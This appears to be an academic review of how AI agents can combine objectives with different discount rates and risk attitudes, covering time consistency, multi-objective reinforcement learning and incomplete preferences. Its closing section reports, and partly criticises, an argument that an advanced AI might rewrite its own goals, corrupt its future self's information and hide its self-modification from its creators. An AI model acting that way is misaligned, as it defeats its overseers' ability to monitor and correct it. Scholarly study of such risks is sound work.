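Economists had already found similar impossibilities for groups of people. Zuber's *The aggregation of preferences* (2011) shows that a social preference that respects unanimity can ignore history and be time-consistent only if individual utilities are additive and the social preference is a linear combination of them. If postponing two options equally must also leave their social ranking unchanged, everyone must have the same constant discount rate. Zuber's setting allows each person to have a separate stream of consumption.

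Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, study people who share at least some of their consumption. In their example, Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 and Patience has 0.8. Their combined value is 20 for 10 units today and 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5 for 15 units tomorrow, so they take the 10. When both options are a day later, the combined values are 13 and 13.35, so they wait for the 15. Jackson and Yariv prove that any method of combining different discounters' utilities is time-inconsistent if it respects unanimity and doesn't just follow one member. The published version, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), also reports that non-dictatorial voting methods produce intransitive decisions.

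A weighted sum of exponential discounters looks present-biased. Jackson and Yariv note that discount factors spread evenly across a population produce hyperbolic discounting. The average of γᵗ over all γ from 0 to 1 is 1/(1 + t), the hyperbolic function with k = 1 that Moghimi and colleagues used in their grid. Hyperbolic choices may therefore come from a group, or a set of objectives, in which no member discounts hyperbolically.

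Jackson and Yariv conclude that inconsistency is unavoidable, yet Pitis's agent is consistent. Millner and Heal explain how both can be true by separating three properties. Time consistency requires today's best plan to remain best later. Time invariance requires the agent to rank future streams the same way at every date, with delays measured from that date. Stationarity requires that, at a single date, postponing two options by the same amount doesn't change their ranking. Any two of these properties imply the third. A group whose members have different discount factors can't be stationary unless one member decides everything, so it can be time-consistent or time-invariant but not both. Jackson and Yariv assumed time invariance. The procrastinating agent is time-invariant, while the agent with changing weights is time-consistent.

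This distinction also affects how to interpret Jackson and Yariv's laboratory results. Their subjects chose streams for other people who had different discount factors. Three quarters of these planners were present-biased, and fewer than 2 percent were time-consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. But as Millner and Heal point out, each subject made one-off choices, such as 105 now or 160 a period later, and then chose between the same amounts with both dates postponed. The answers are strong evidence against stationarity, but they can't show whether the planners would have abandoned a plan, because nobody asked them to choose again after the first period had passed.

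### Why the most patient member takes over

We can also describe the weight update by rescaling the weights so that they always add up to 1. Alcalá (2016), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, shows that the combined discount factor is then the weighted average of the individual ones. In the procrastination example, it is 0.70 on the first day, then 0.76, 0.81 and 0.84, and it approaches 0.9 as the weight on work approaches 1.

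Christian Gollier and Richard Zeckhauser found the same drift in a model where a planner divides consumption within a group. Pakhnin's *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2021) reports their result that the group's discount rate is an average of its members' rates, with more weight on members who better tolerate fluctuations in consumption. Under standard assumptions, this rate falls towards that of the most patient member.

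Pakhnin compares this with Martin Weitzman's results on uncertain interest rates. If the correct annual rate is equally likely to be 1 or 7 percent, averaging the two discount factors gives an effective rate of 3.9 percent for one year but 1.7 percent for a century. The rate falls because the 7 percent case contributes almost nothing to the average after 100 years. The mathematics is the same, but Weitzman's weights are probabilities, whereas the weights here represent how much each member counts.

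Because of this drift, the less patient members eventually lose nearly all their weight, even when the differences in patience are small. If Alice has a discount factor of 0.99 and Bob has 0.98, Bob's weight relative to Alice's halves about every 68 steps. After 1,000 steps, it has fallen by a factor of about 26,000. Pakhnin concludes that in models with private consumption, everyone but the most patient person eventually starves under any efficient allocation that gives everyone some initial weight.

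Whether this is unfair depends partly on what Bob received earlier. Millner and Heal imagine twins who inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient. A planner who keeps to the original weights gives each twin half and never needs to intervene again. A time-invariant planner returns after ten years, finds that Ada has spent most of her share, and takes some of Bertha's savings to make them equal again. Millner and Heal expect most people to side with Bertha. On this view, Bob's declining weight follows from giving him what he wanted, which was more at the start.

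The twins also show that a designer may not need a combined objective. If each principal's benefits are separate, as with hours of a robot's time, the designer can give each person a budget and let them decide when to spend it. This doesn't work for something everyone shares. Pakhnin's example is a village fishing ground, where the fish move about and nobody can own a fixed part of the stock.

### Which condition to give up

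A designer who doesn't want history-dependent weights has to reject another of Pitis's conditions. The most tempting one to reject is Pareto indifference, because the agent can then use one discount factor for everyone. Suppose an agent serves Constantine and Patience using the average of their discount factors, 0.65. It can provide either 40 now and another 100 two steps later, or 130 at the next step. Constantine values both options at 65, and Patience values both at 104. The agent values them at 82.25 and 84.5, so it prefers the 130. It would still prefer the single payment if it were reduced to 128, even though both people would then be better off with the two payments.

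A critic could reply that unanimity deserves less respect when people agree for different reasons. Zuber describes this problem for beliefs, where two people may favour the same gamble only because each holds a belief the other thinks is false. Some economists therefore apply the Pareto condition only where people share beliefs. But two conflicting beliefs can't both be true, whereas Constantine and Patience may both be right about what they want. The critic's reply seems stronger when a discount factor reflects a mistake or an engineering convenience than when it reflects a considered preference.

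Another possibility is to give up expected utility for the combined preference. In 1967 Peter Diamond objected that Harsanyi's theorem does not account for the value of giving people a fair chance. If only Alice or Bob can have the robot today and they have equal weights, the weighted sum is the same whether the agent gives it to Alice or tosses a coin. Many people prefer the coin. But if Alice wins the toss, an agent that looks only at the future has the same reason to toss again as it had before. To stick to the result, it must remember that Bob has had his chance, so giving up expected utility to allow for fairness still leaves the agent either history-dependent or inconsistent.

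Time consistency is harder to give up, at least for an agent that re-plans each day, because that is the agent that never starts work. The remaining option is to drop independence from history, as Pitis does. The agent then needs some memory, and objectives with higher discount rates lose influence over time.

That drawback seems acceptable when the agent serves the same people throughout, but it is more serious when the principals change. Millner and Heal describe a country that discovers enough oil to last for generations. Each generation decides how much to extract, based on its own members' views about how much the future matters. Millner and Heal think a time-invariant model describes such decisions better, since past citizens no longer have a say, but they don't claim that this makes the decisions right. An AI agent that lasts for generations could give past citizens a say by following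 weights chosen before its current principals were born. Pitis recognises that his rule can make the first period a dictator over later ones, and some compromise rules also count later preferences.

### Objectives that also differ in their attitude to risk

Objectives may also involve different degrees of caution. Harsanyi's theorem allows this as long as each attitude takes the form of a utility function. Suppose that objective i has CARA utility 1 − exp(−αᵢGᵢ) over its whole return Gᵢ, discounted by γᵢ. If Pᵢ is the discounted sum of its rewards before step t and G is its return from then on, the exponential separates into two factors:

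exp(−αᵢPᵢ) × exp(−αᵢγᵢᵗG).

The first factor changes the weight of the objective, and the second shrinks its effective risk aversion. So the agent needs to track two numbers for each objective, the rewards collected and the discount so far. An objective also loses weight as it gains reward. With α = 0.5 and no discounting, an objective that has already gained 4 has exp(−2), or about 14 percent, of its original weight, so the agent turns to objectives it has neglected.

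Attitudes to uncertainty that don't fit expected utility are harder to combine. Zuber considers a broad class of preferences for cases where the probabilities may be unknown, including those of people who prepare for the worst. He proves that a combined preference from this class can respect unanimity only if everyone maximises expected utility and shares the same beliefs. The proof assumes that for each person there are two options between which only that person has a preference.

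In a small example of the conflict, Alice and Bob each judge an option by its worst possible outcome. One option flips a coin of unknown bias, giving Alice 2 and Bob nothing if it lands heads, and Bob 2 and Alice nothing if it lands tails. The other option gives each of them a certain 0.5. Both prefer the certain 0.5, because the coin might leave them with nothing. But an agent that adds their utilities gets a total of 2 from the coin however it lands, and only 1 from the alternative. If it respects their unanimous preference, it chooses an option certain to produce a lower total.

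Some positive results exist for recursive preferences, which separate risk aversion from intertemporal substitution. Alcalá mentions a model by Bernard Dumas and colleagues that combines agents with preferences of the Kreps–Porteus type, but the aggregation result requires all the agents to have the same risk aversion.

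## The view that objectives should stay separate until someone chooses

All the views so far give each plan a single value, so a designer has to settle the trade-offs before the agent starts. Multi-objective reinforcement learning postpones that decision. At every step, the agent receives a vector of rewards, one for each objective, so every policy has a vector of expected returns. The designer finds several good policies, and a person picks one after seeing what each would achieve.

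### The case for separate rewards

Engineers usually combine objectives by trial and error. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir that also generates electricity. The engineer sets a penalty for floods, a reward for power and a penalty for unmet irrigation demand, trains the agent, and then changes the numbers until the agent's behaviour looks acceptable. This tests only a few of the possible weightings, so an acceptable policy may be far from the best one. The engineer also has to guess at preferences that belong to the government or to the people around the reservoir.

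Hayes and colleagues add that a single reward makes mistakes hard to explain. If a robot breaks a vase, its designer may learn only that swerving would have lowered the expected return by 3.451. With separate rewards, the designer can see that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting a dog by 0.5 percent. The designer can then ask whether that estimate was wrong or the robot gave too much weight to the risk of hitting the dog.

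Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, identify three situations in which combining several objectives into one is impossible, infeasible or undesirable. Sometimes nobody knows the weights until later, for example when they are market prices. Sometimes people can't state their weights, though they could choose between finished policies. Sometimes people know exactly what they want, but their preferences aren't a weighted sum of the objectives, and combining the objectives into one reward makes planning intractable.

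Silver and colleagues had dismissed multi-objective methods as solutions to special cases. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that the single reward is the special case, since it is a vector of length one. They also argue that one reward signal can't combine pain, which needs an immediate response, with hunger, which can wait for hours or days. That conclusion seems too strong, because Pitis's changing weights do combine objectives with different time scales once the state tracks them. The stronger argument for separate rewards is that nobody has to choose the starting weights before seeing the results.

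### Finding the policies worth offering

Suppose an agent runs a new reservoir whose spillway won't be ready until spring. Storing more water this winter would let farmers irrigate more land, making every harvest larger from this year on. It would also raise the chance of a flood this winter, which would damage the town but not the fields.

| Plan | Harvest per year | Harvest return, γ = 0.9 | Harvest return, γ = 0.95 | Chance of a flood |
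|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 10 | 20 | 1% |
| Medium | 1.6 | 16 | 32 | 3% |
| High | 3 | 30 | 60 | 5% |

One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. With γ = 0.9, Medium would dominate a plan with a return of 12 and a 4 percent chance of a flood, so the designer could discard that plan without knowing anyone's weights. None of the three plans in the table dominates another. The undominated policies make up the Pareto front.

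A weighted sum can miss some of them. If the designer subtracts a penalty of λ for each percentage point of flood risk, the plans score 10 − λ, 16 − 3λ and 30 − 5λ when γ = 0.9. High is best if λ is below 5, and Low if it is above 5. Medium is never best, because High beats it whenever λ is below 7 and Low beats it whenever λ is above 3. Vamplew and colleagues note that this happens wherever the front is concave. Yet a town council could reasonably want Medium, for example if 3 percent is the highest risk its insurer will accept.

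Tossing a coin to choose between Low and High would give an expected return of 20 with a 3 percent chance of a flood, which is better than Medium. Hayes and colleagues explain that mixtures of the policies that are best under some weighted sum are enough to cover every other trade-off between expected returns, if random policies are acceptable. But people may not accept random policies. If the coin lands on High, the town faces a 5 percent risk of a flood. Hayes and colleagues expect that patients would likewise object to a doctor who chose their medicine at random.

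If mixtures are acceptable, the designer can run an ordinary single-reward algorithm several times with different weights. A method called Optimistic Linear Support chooses which weights to try. In the example, λ = 0 produces High and a very large λ produces Low. These two plans tie at λ = 5, where each scores 5, so the method runs the algorithm again there and stops if no plan scores more than 5. If mixtures are not acceptable, the algorithm must keep every undominated vector of returns for each state, rather than one value, as it works backwards. These sets can grow very large, and the best policies may depend on the rewards collected so far. Hayes and colleagues therefore recommend learning as much as possible about the user's preferences before computing anything.

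A person can look through a short list of policies. For longer lists, Luisa Zintgraf and colleagues developed a method that models the user's utility from their comparisons of pairs of policies. Seeing the policies' results can also reveal a missing objective. Hayes and colleagues imagine a traffic system that keeps pollution low across a city but leaves it high around a school, so the council makes pollution near schools a separate objective.

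*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes how Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers in the United States. They recorded the deaths, regional differences in access and transport distances under each rule, identified the dominated rules, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

The standard model in Hayes and colleagues' guide uses one discount factor, γ, for every objective, but a designer could give each objective its own and show the resulting returns side by side to the person choosing. That person then has to choose once and keep to the choice, because choosing again each day could bring back the procrastination in Pitis's example.

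### The average outcome and the outcome of one run

Suppose a policy is equally likely to return (2, 0) or (0, 2) on two objectives. The user needs both, so utility is the product of the two returns. The expected return vector is (1, 1), which has a utility of 1. But every run returns 0 on one objective, so the expected utility is 0.

Researchers call the score of 1 the scalarised expected return (SER) and the score of 0 the expected scalarised return (ESR). The two agree if utility is a weighted sum, but otherwise they can rank policies differently. A policy that always returns (0.9, 0.9) scores 0.81 on both, so it is worse than the gamble under SER and better under ESR.

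*Multi-Objective Coordination Graphs for the Expected Scalarised Returns with Generative Flow Models* (2022) recommends SER when the user's utility comes from many runs of the policy and ESR when it comes from one. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter with a flexible employer, for whom early days make up for late ones, so the average journey matters. If the employer instead fines every late arrival, each journey has to go well on its own. ESR also applies to a patient who can choose a treatment only once.

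The difference shrinks quickly if the user cares about the average of n independent runs. The expected product in the example is then 1 − 1/n, which is 0 for one run, 0.5 for two and 0.99 for 100. But this reasoning applies only if the same person benefits from all the runs. A hospital may use a policy on a thousand patients, but one patient's good result doesn't compensate another for a bad one, so ESR is still the right criterion.

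*Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes ESR as "naturally risk-aware", which doesn't always mean risk-averse. Under ESR, the attitude to risk of the user with product utility depends on whether the objectives rise and fall together. This user prefers a certain (1, 1) to the gamble on (2, 0) or (0, 2), but prefers an even gamble on (0, 0) or (2, 2) to a certain (1, 1), because that gamble has an expected product of 2.

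Planning for ESR is harder, as it is for any curved utility of the whole return. ESR also changes which policies should be offered to the user. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) compares whole distributions when nobody knows the utility function. One policy dominates another if it is never more likely to end at or below any given pair of levels, and is less likely to for at least one pair. This comparison is safe only if having more of one objective doesn't make the other more valuable. It ranks the gamble on (2, 0) or (0, 2) above the gamble on (0, 0) or (2, 2), because only the second gamble can leave the user with nothing on both objectives. The user with product utility would prefer the second gamble, because its expected product is 2 and the first gamble's is 0.

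### Limits, priorities and sensitivity analysis

Designers can also settle a trade-off by setting a limit on one objective or giving one strict priority over another, or they can check how much the exact weights matter. Each approach handles patience differently.

In the reservoir example, a designer might ask for the largest harvest return with a flood risk of at most 3 percent. If the agent can't mix plans, the best choice is Medium at either discount factor. Algorithms often enforce such a limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty λ that rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it is below. With γ = 0.9, λ settles around 5, where Low and High tie and an even mixture of them meets the limit exactly. An algorithm that can't mix the plans may alternate between Low and High and never find Medium.

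The multiplier also measures how much the expected return rises when the designer relaxes the limit. If the limit is relaxed to 4 percent, the best mixture uses High three quarters of the time and the expected return rises from 20 to 25, so the extra percentage point of flood risk adds 5 units of harvest. Raising γ to 0.95 increases this gain to 10, because later harvests count for more while the flood risk is still confined to this winter. The change in γ doesn't affect the agent's behaviour, because the limit stays the same.

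A fixed penalty doesn't offer this protection. With λ fixed at 7, the agent chooses Low when γ = 0.9, because Low scores 3 and the other two options each score −5. When γ = 0.95, it chooses High, which scores 25, against 13 for Low and 11 for Medium. A designer who raises γ only to make the agent more patient therefore also raises the flood risk from 1 to 5 percent.

Limits have a different problem if the agent discounts harm as well as harvests. With γ = 0.9, a 5 percent limit on discounted flood risk would allow a 14 percent chance of a flood ten years from now. To prevent this, the designer has to apply the limit to undiscounted risk.

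Under a lexicographic order, the agent minimises flood risk and considers the harvest only to break ties. It chooses Low whatever the value of γ, and it would give up the whole harvest to reduce the risk from 1 to 0.99 percent. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, want this kind of priority for shutdown instructions, so that no amount of progress on a task could justify ignoring one. But exact ties are rare when outcomes are uncertain, so an agent that puts the probability of compliance first may spend almost all its effort on tiny improvements in that probability.

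A threshold makes the priority less extreme. If the agent treats all flood risks up to 3 percent as equally good, it chooses the plan with the largest harvest among those that qualify, which is Medium. But it would reject a plan with a risk of 3.01 percent, however large the harvest.

Another rule, one of Skalse and Abate's examples, counts how many targets a policy meets. Suppose the targets are a harvest return of at least 15 and a flood risk of at most 3 percent. Only Medium meets both when γ = 0.9. When γ = 0.95, Low meets both as well, even though the harvests haven't changed. A designer could avoid this by setting the target in harvest per year.

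Sensitivity analysis keeps the weighted sum and checks whether reasonable changes to the numbers alter the decision. Low and High tie when the risk penalty λ equals 0.5/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Suppose the designer starts with λ = 9 and γ = 0.9, which favour Low. Low is still best if only λ falls to 6 or only γ rises to 0.94, but High is best if both change. Testing λ and γ separately would therefore make the decision look more robust than it is.

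Wang notes that much engineering research on self-driving cars studies how sensitive the cars' planners are to the weights on safety, comfort and progress. The aim is to find weights that work reliably across driving conditions, and nobody claims that these weights express a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk.

### Training language models on several objectives

Recent work applies similar methods to language models, where objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) presents MOPO, a method that maximises one primary objective while keeping the others above adjustable lower bounds. It learns from comparisons between pairs of responses, without a numerical reward for each response. Models with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way on human preference data earned higher rewards than the baselines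 and Pareto-dominated them.

Other projects use weights. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) aims for a small portfolio of models that covers many possible weightings, much like the reservoir menu. Its objective is a weighted sum of expected rewards minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. *Meta-Aligner* (2026) also gives each response a vector of scores and a set of weights that sum to 1. *VC-Soup* (2026) fine-tunes a separate model for each value, then adds weighted versions of the parameter changes to produce a combined model. Conflicting changes can interfere with one another and lower the combined model's quality.

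These objectives mostly leave out delay, because they score a complete response. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) has a discount factor, γ, and estimates value separately for each objective, but it uses the same γ for all of them. Each step is one token (a word or part of a word), so a γ below 1 would discount rewards for later words in the response, not later events in the user's life.

Their treatment of risk is also limited, because they average the rewards. *VC-Soup* allows a utility function to combine the values, but applies it to expected rewards, as SER does. Suppose a model gives helpful but harmful answers half the time and harmless but useless ones the other half. If utility is the product of helpfulness and harmlessness, this model can score as well as one whose answers are always moderately good on both. Someone who asks a single question gets only one of those answers, so ESR would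 be the better criterion. The penalty for diverging from the reference model doesn't fix this, because it measures how much the distribution of responses has changed rather than how bad the worst responses are.

### When nobody is there to ask

An autonomous agent may have to choose before it can consult anyone. Wang points out that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice back to its driver would defeat its own purpose and could be dangerous. People can partly solve this by choosing a policy in advance instead of approving every action. For example, a passenger could settle the trade-off between speed and comfort before the journey. This is harder when nobody foresaw the choice, or when people have seen the options and still can't rank them.

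In such cases, a person's preferences may be incomplete, meaning they neither prefer one option nor find the two equally good. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of choosing between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. If the two options were equally good, a slightly higher income in one country would settle the choice, but here it wouldn't.

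*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warns that an agent with incomplete preferences may have no way to decide between two actions. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports a common defence of completeness, that people do choose in the end. But a choice doesn't have to express a preference, since people also choose arbitrarily.

Nau, in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, shows that dropping completeness replaces a single expected utility with a set of them. Wang suggests a similar design for AI agents, with several sets of weights, where the agent prefers an option only if it ranks higher under all of them. Suppose the reservoir agent, with γ = 0.9, uses penalties of both 4 and 6 per percentage point of flood risk. High scores 10 and Low scores 6 under the lower penalty, but High scores 0 and Low scores 4 under the higher one, so the agent prefers neither. It isn't indifferent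 between them, because adding 1 to Low's return still wouldn't make it prefer Low.

The agent can then ask someone, pick arbitrarily or revise its own objectives until it has a preference. Wang thinks that picking arbitrarily is fine for a holiday destination but often inappropriate for a grave decision, and that letting agents revise their objectives could lead them to pursue goals that people don't share. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) tests whether language models ask when they should. In one task, people rank objects and the model has to allocate the objects. If no allocation is best under every permitted interpretation of the instructions, the model should ask for the missing comparison or ask which objective applies.

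*Why Not Subagents?*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, argues that incomplete preferences lead agents to choose dominated strategies. Suppose the reservoir agent starts with an improved version of Low that returns 11. It may switch to High, because it has no preference between them, and then to the ordinary Low plan for the same reason. It ends up with the same flood risk but a return of 10 instead of 11.

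Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* offers a rule that prevents this. The agent plans ahead and, among the plans it finds acceptable, avoids any that is worse than one it could have chosen earlier. After giving up the improved Low plan for High, it won't switch to the ordinary Low plan. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule avoids dominated plans, even when chance events affect the outcome. This agent needs a memory too, because its current options alone give it no reason to reject the ordinary Low plan.

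A commenter on Petersen's post objects that the agent still completes its preferences under this rule, just at the first step. Petersen answers that choosing an option doesn't make it the only permissible one. A mule that can't compare hay with water has to walk towards one of them, and its direction then shows where it will end up, but it could permissibly have chosen either. This defends the agent's rationality well, but it is less helpful to a designer who wanted a person to choose, because an agent that commits to an arbitrary plan settles the trade-off before anyone can object.

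Risk creates a further difficulty. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that incomplete preferences over a sufficiently rich set of options can't satisfy both independence and a plausible condition called negative dominance. Negative dominance requires an agent that prefers one gamble to another to prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second.

Suppose an agent uses two sets of weights, 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9, and compares an even gamble on (3, 0) or (0, 3) with a certain (1, 1). Under both sets, the gamble is worth 1.5 and the certain option is worth 1, so the agent prefers the gamble. But each outcome of the gamble is worth 2.7 under one set and 0.3 under the other, so the agent doesn't prefer either outcome to (1, 1). It therefore chooses the gamble knowing that it won't prefer the result to the certain option.

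Incomplete preferences also affect what an agent learns from people. Developers often train language models on comparisons in which a person has to pick one of two answers. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person forced to choose between options they can't compare will look irrational to the agent, because they may choose differently next time. An agent that is confident about what a person wants, and considers the person irrational, has less reason to defer to them. Benavoli and colleagues would drop the assumption that people can always rank the options. Wang doubts that adding an "incommensurable" answer to such comparisons would work at scale, because most people can't reliably distinguish it from indifference or uncertainty.

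## Whether the agent should keep to its first plan

A person who chooses among finished policies must still decide whether the agent may change course later. Pitis, like Moghimi and colleagues, keeps the agent consistent by having it judge every step by the preferences it held at the start. An agent could instead act on whatever it prefers at each moment, or it could expect its preferences to change and plan around that.

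### Three kinds of planner

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagines a person who discounts future events by their distance from the present and can reconsider a plan at any time. Someone may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday, a reason that applies equally in June and on the day. But if they value the champagne more only because it is close, they will value it more as the date approaches and may abandon an earlier plan.

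A naive planner doesn't foresee that its preferences will change. It makes the best plan by its current preferences and makes a new one when they shift. (Strotz calls such a person a spendthrift.) A committed planner knows that it will change its mind, so it removes some of its later options or arranges a penalty for using them. A sophisticated planner also knows this but can't bind itself, so it picks the best plan among those it won't later abandon.

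*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) describes an agent that gives a reward t days away the weight 1/(1 + t). On Tuesday it can take a reward of 16 immediately or wait until Wednesday for 30. On Monday these are worth 8 and 10 to the agent, so it wants to wait. On Tuesday they are worth 16 and 15, so it takes the 16. Suppose it can also take 9 on Monday and give up Tuesday's choice.

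| Planner | What it does | Reward | Value on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | Rules out the 16 in advance | 30 on Wednesday | 10 |
| Sophisticated | Takes the 9, knowing it wouldn't wait for the 30 | 9 on Monday | 9 |
| Naive | Plans to wait for the 30, then takes the 16 | 16 on Tuesday | 8 |

This ranking depends on the agent's preferences on Monday. Without discounting, the naive planner gets 16 and the sophisticated planner gets 9, so foresight leaves the agent 7 worse off.

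Foresight helps in some problems but not others. *Here, there and everywhere* (2026) compares the two planners in a control problem where the naive one keeps treating its current position as its target. The sophisticated planner always has the lower expected cost, as judged from the start. But Robert Pollak showed in 1968 that a saver with logarithmic utility behaves the same with or without foresight.

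Foresight may not help the procrastinating agent either. If it expects to play on every later day whatever it does now, playing today is worth 1.00 and working today is worth 0.80, so it plays. But if it believes that a single day of play would lead to playing forever, working every day is worth 3.00 and playing today is worth 1.00, so it works. Both patterns are equilibria, meaning that the agent can't gain by deviating on any day, given how it will respond later. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) proves that such an equilibrium exists under fairly general conditions, but notes that it isn't always clear that the agent should follow it. Learning algorithms for sophisticated planners are also scarce. According to *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026), almost all continuous-time methods assume consistent preferences.

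### The case for consistency

An agent that keeps changing its plan can end up with a result that it would reject on any day. The procrastinating agent, for example, plays forever, although on every day it would rather work forever. The weekday example doesn't quite show this, because on Tuesday the agent gets what it wants at that point.

A trader could also exploit a naive planner. Suppose the agent has a right to 16 on Tuesday. On Monday it values that right at 8 and a right to 30 on Wednesday at 10, so it will pay 1 to exchange the first for the second. On Tuesday it values the 16 at 16 and the 30 at only 15, so it will pay another 0.5 to change back. It is now back where it started but has lost 1.5 in fees, and the trader can repeat this the following week. A sophisticated planner would refuse the first trade because it would foresee the second.

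Even a sophisticated planner would pay for a reliable way to bind itself to its plan, which a consistent agent doesn't need. Strotz saw many people give up interest to bind themselves in this way. They joined savings clubs that paid poor rates, and he took his own salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner.

An inconsistent agent can also gain on Monday by changing what it will want on Tuesday. This gives it a reason to tamper with its own goals, which makes it harder to oversee.

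Some time inconsistency comes from careless design and is easy to remove. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) calls time inconsistency "an artifact of bad planning" and contrasts a planning horizon that slides forward with a fixed lifetime. Suppose a prize grows by 1 each day until the agent takes it. An agent that counts only today's and tomorrow's rewards always waits for tomorrow's larger prize, so it never takes the prize. An agent that counts rewards equally over a fixed lifetime of ten days takes the prize on the tenth day.

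### The case against

The drawback of consistency is that preferences at the first step decide everything that follows. Pitis calls this a first-period dictatorship and notes that it is, in a sense, what consistency means. He doesn't think the current generation should have to carry out its ancestors' preferences.

Giving every generation some weight doesn't solve the problem. If the generations never end and their utilities are bounded, some finite group of early generations still determines the outcome. For example, if each generation counts half as much as the one before, the first ten have 99.9 percent of the weight.

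How serious this problem is depends on why preferences change. A consistent plan can allow for new information by specifying what the agent should do in each case. Changes in values are harder to plan for. Suppose Alice and Bob set up a household robot at forty and still use it at seventy. If its objective is to do whatever they want at any given time, the robot can follow their new wishes and stay consistent. But somebody has to decide at the start how much those later wishes count when they conflict with the earlier ones.

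Pitis also considers removing time from the objective by choosing the stationary policy with the best average value over the states it visits. In the procrastination example, that policy is to work every day, which is worth 3.00. But playing once and then working is worth 3.20 to the first decision-maker and leaves later ones no worse off, so the time-neutral rule violates the Pareto principle. Pitis cites earlier results that no rule can both satisfy that principle and treat every generation equally.

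### Two compromises

Pitis proposes two compromises, both of which rely on a discounting agent caring little about the distant future. If the procrastinating agent plays once and then works for 30 days, it has already earned 3.09, more than it would get from working forever.

Under N-step commitment, the agent updates its weights as a consistent agent would for N steps, then resets them. The procrastinating agent therefore plays once every N days. The first decision-maker values this at 2.09 when N = 2, 3.04 when N = 10 and 3.19 when N = 30. However, the agent still abandons its plan at every reset. It is also slow to respond to its principals. If they change their minds on the second day of a block, the agent doesn't respond until the next block.

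Historical discounting phases out old preferences gradually. Let yᵢ be the weight of objective i, and let wᵢ be the weight that the current decision-maker would give it. After each step,

new yᵢ = η × (yᵢ × γᵢ/γ) + (1 − η) × wᵢ.

With η = 1, the agent keeps to the first plan. With η = 0, it starts afresh at every step.

Pitis tests the rule on a version of the procrastination example in which preferences change. Over the first ten steps, a preference for occasional play replaces the original preference for play. Occasional play brings a reward only if the agent hasn't played in the previous nine steps. The new objective has a discount factor of 0.9, the same as work.

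| η | What the agent does | Value to the first decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

With η = 0.9, the first decision-maker loses only 0.095 if the agent abandons the first plan, because the agent doesn't play again until 15 steps after the start, when a day's work counts for about a fifth as much as it did at first. Later decision-makers lose more if the agent keeps to the first plan. Once preferences have changed, playing every ten steps is worth 3.31 to them, while working forever is worth 3.00. This comparison assumes that a unit of value means the same to everyone, which is a familiar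 problem in weighting different principals' preferences.

Historical discounting makes the agent slightly inconsistent at every step. The first decision-maker can foresee the drift and would give up as much as 0.095 to prevent it, so the agent still has a small motive to bind itself. The designer also has to choose η. The common discount factor γ doesn't affect a consistent agent's choices, but it matters here because the new weights aren't discounted. If preferences stay fixed, an agent with η = 0.905 works on the second day when γ = 0.9 but plays when γ = 1.

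### Would an advanced agent bind itself?

Miller and Yampolskiy argue that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) might well have time-inconsistent preferences. If an AGI's utility function emerges unpredictably from its code, they think its preferences will almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. An AGI that copies human preferences may copy their inconsistency too. An agent can be rational as economists define it, with complete and transitive preferences at every moment, and still disagree with its later self.

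In their view, such an agent would treat its later selves as other agents whose behaviour it wants to influence. It could influence them by rewriting its utility function so that a reward t periods ahead gets the weight 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of periods since the rewrite. On Tuesday m = 1, so the 16 is worth 8 and the 30 is worth 10, as they were on Monday, and the agent waits for the 30.

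An agent that can't rewrite itself might try to make its later self keep to the earlier plan, even by reducing that self's intelligence or corrupting its information. Miller and Yampolskiy also suggest that an agent might leave its preferences alone, at least at first, because its creators have blocked the change or because it wants to hide from them that it can modify itself. They add that if the new preferences depend on elapsed time, a later self could alter how much time passes for it by travelling close to the speed of light.

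The weakest step is the claim that inconsistency is almost certain. Most discount functions cause preference reversals only if the agent restarts them at every moment, and the rewritten utility function avoids this by measuring every delay from one fixed date. Miller and Yampolskiy don't explain why an agent with an emergent utility function would restart its discount function. They also note that an agent that can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate discounts money exponentially, so at least some financial choices would be consistent.

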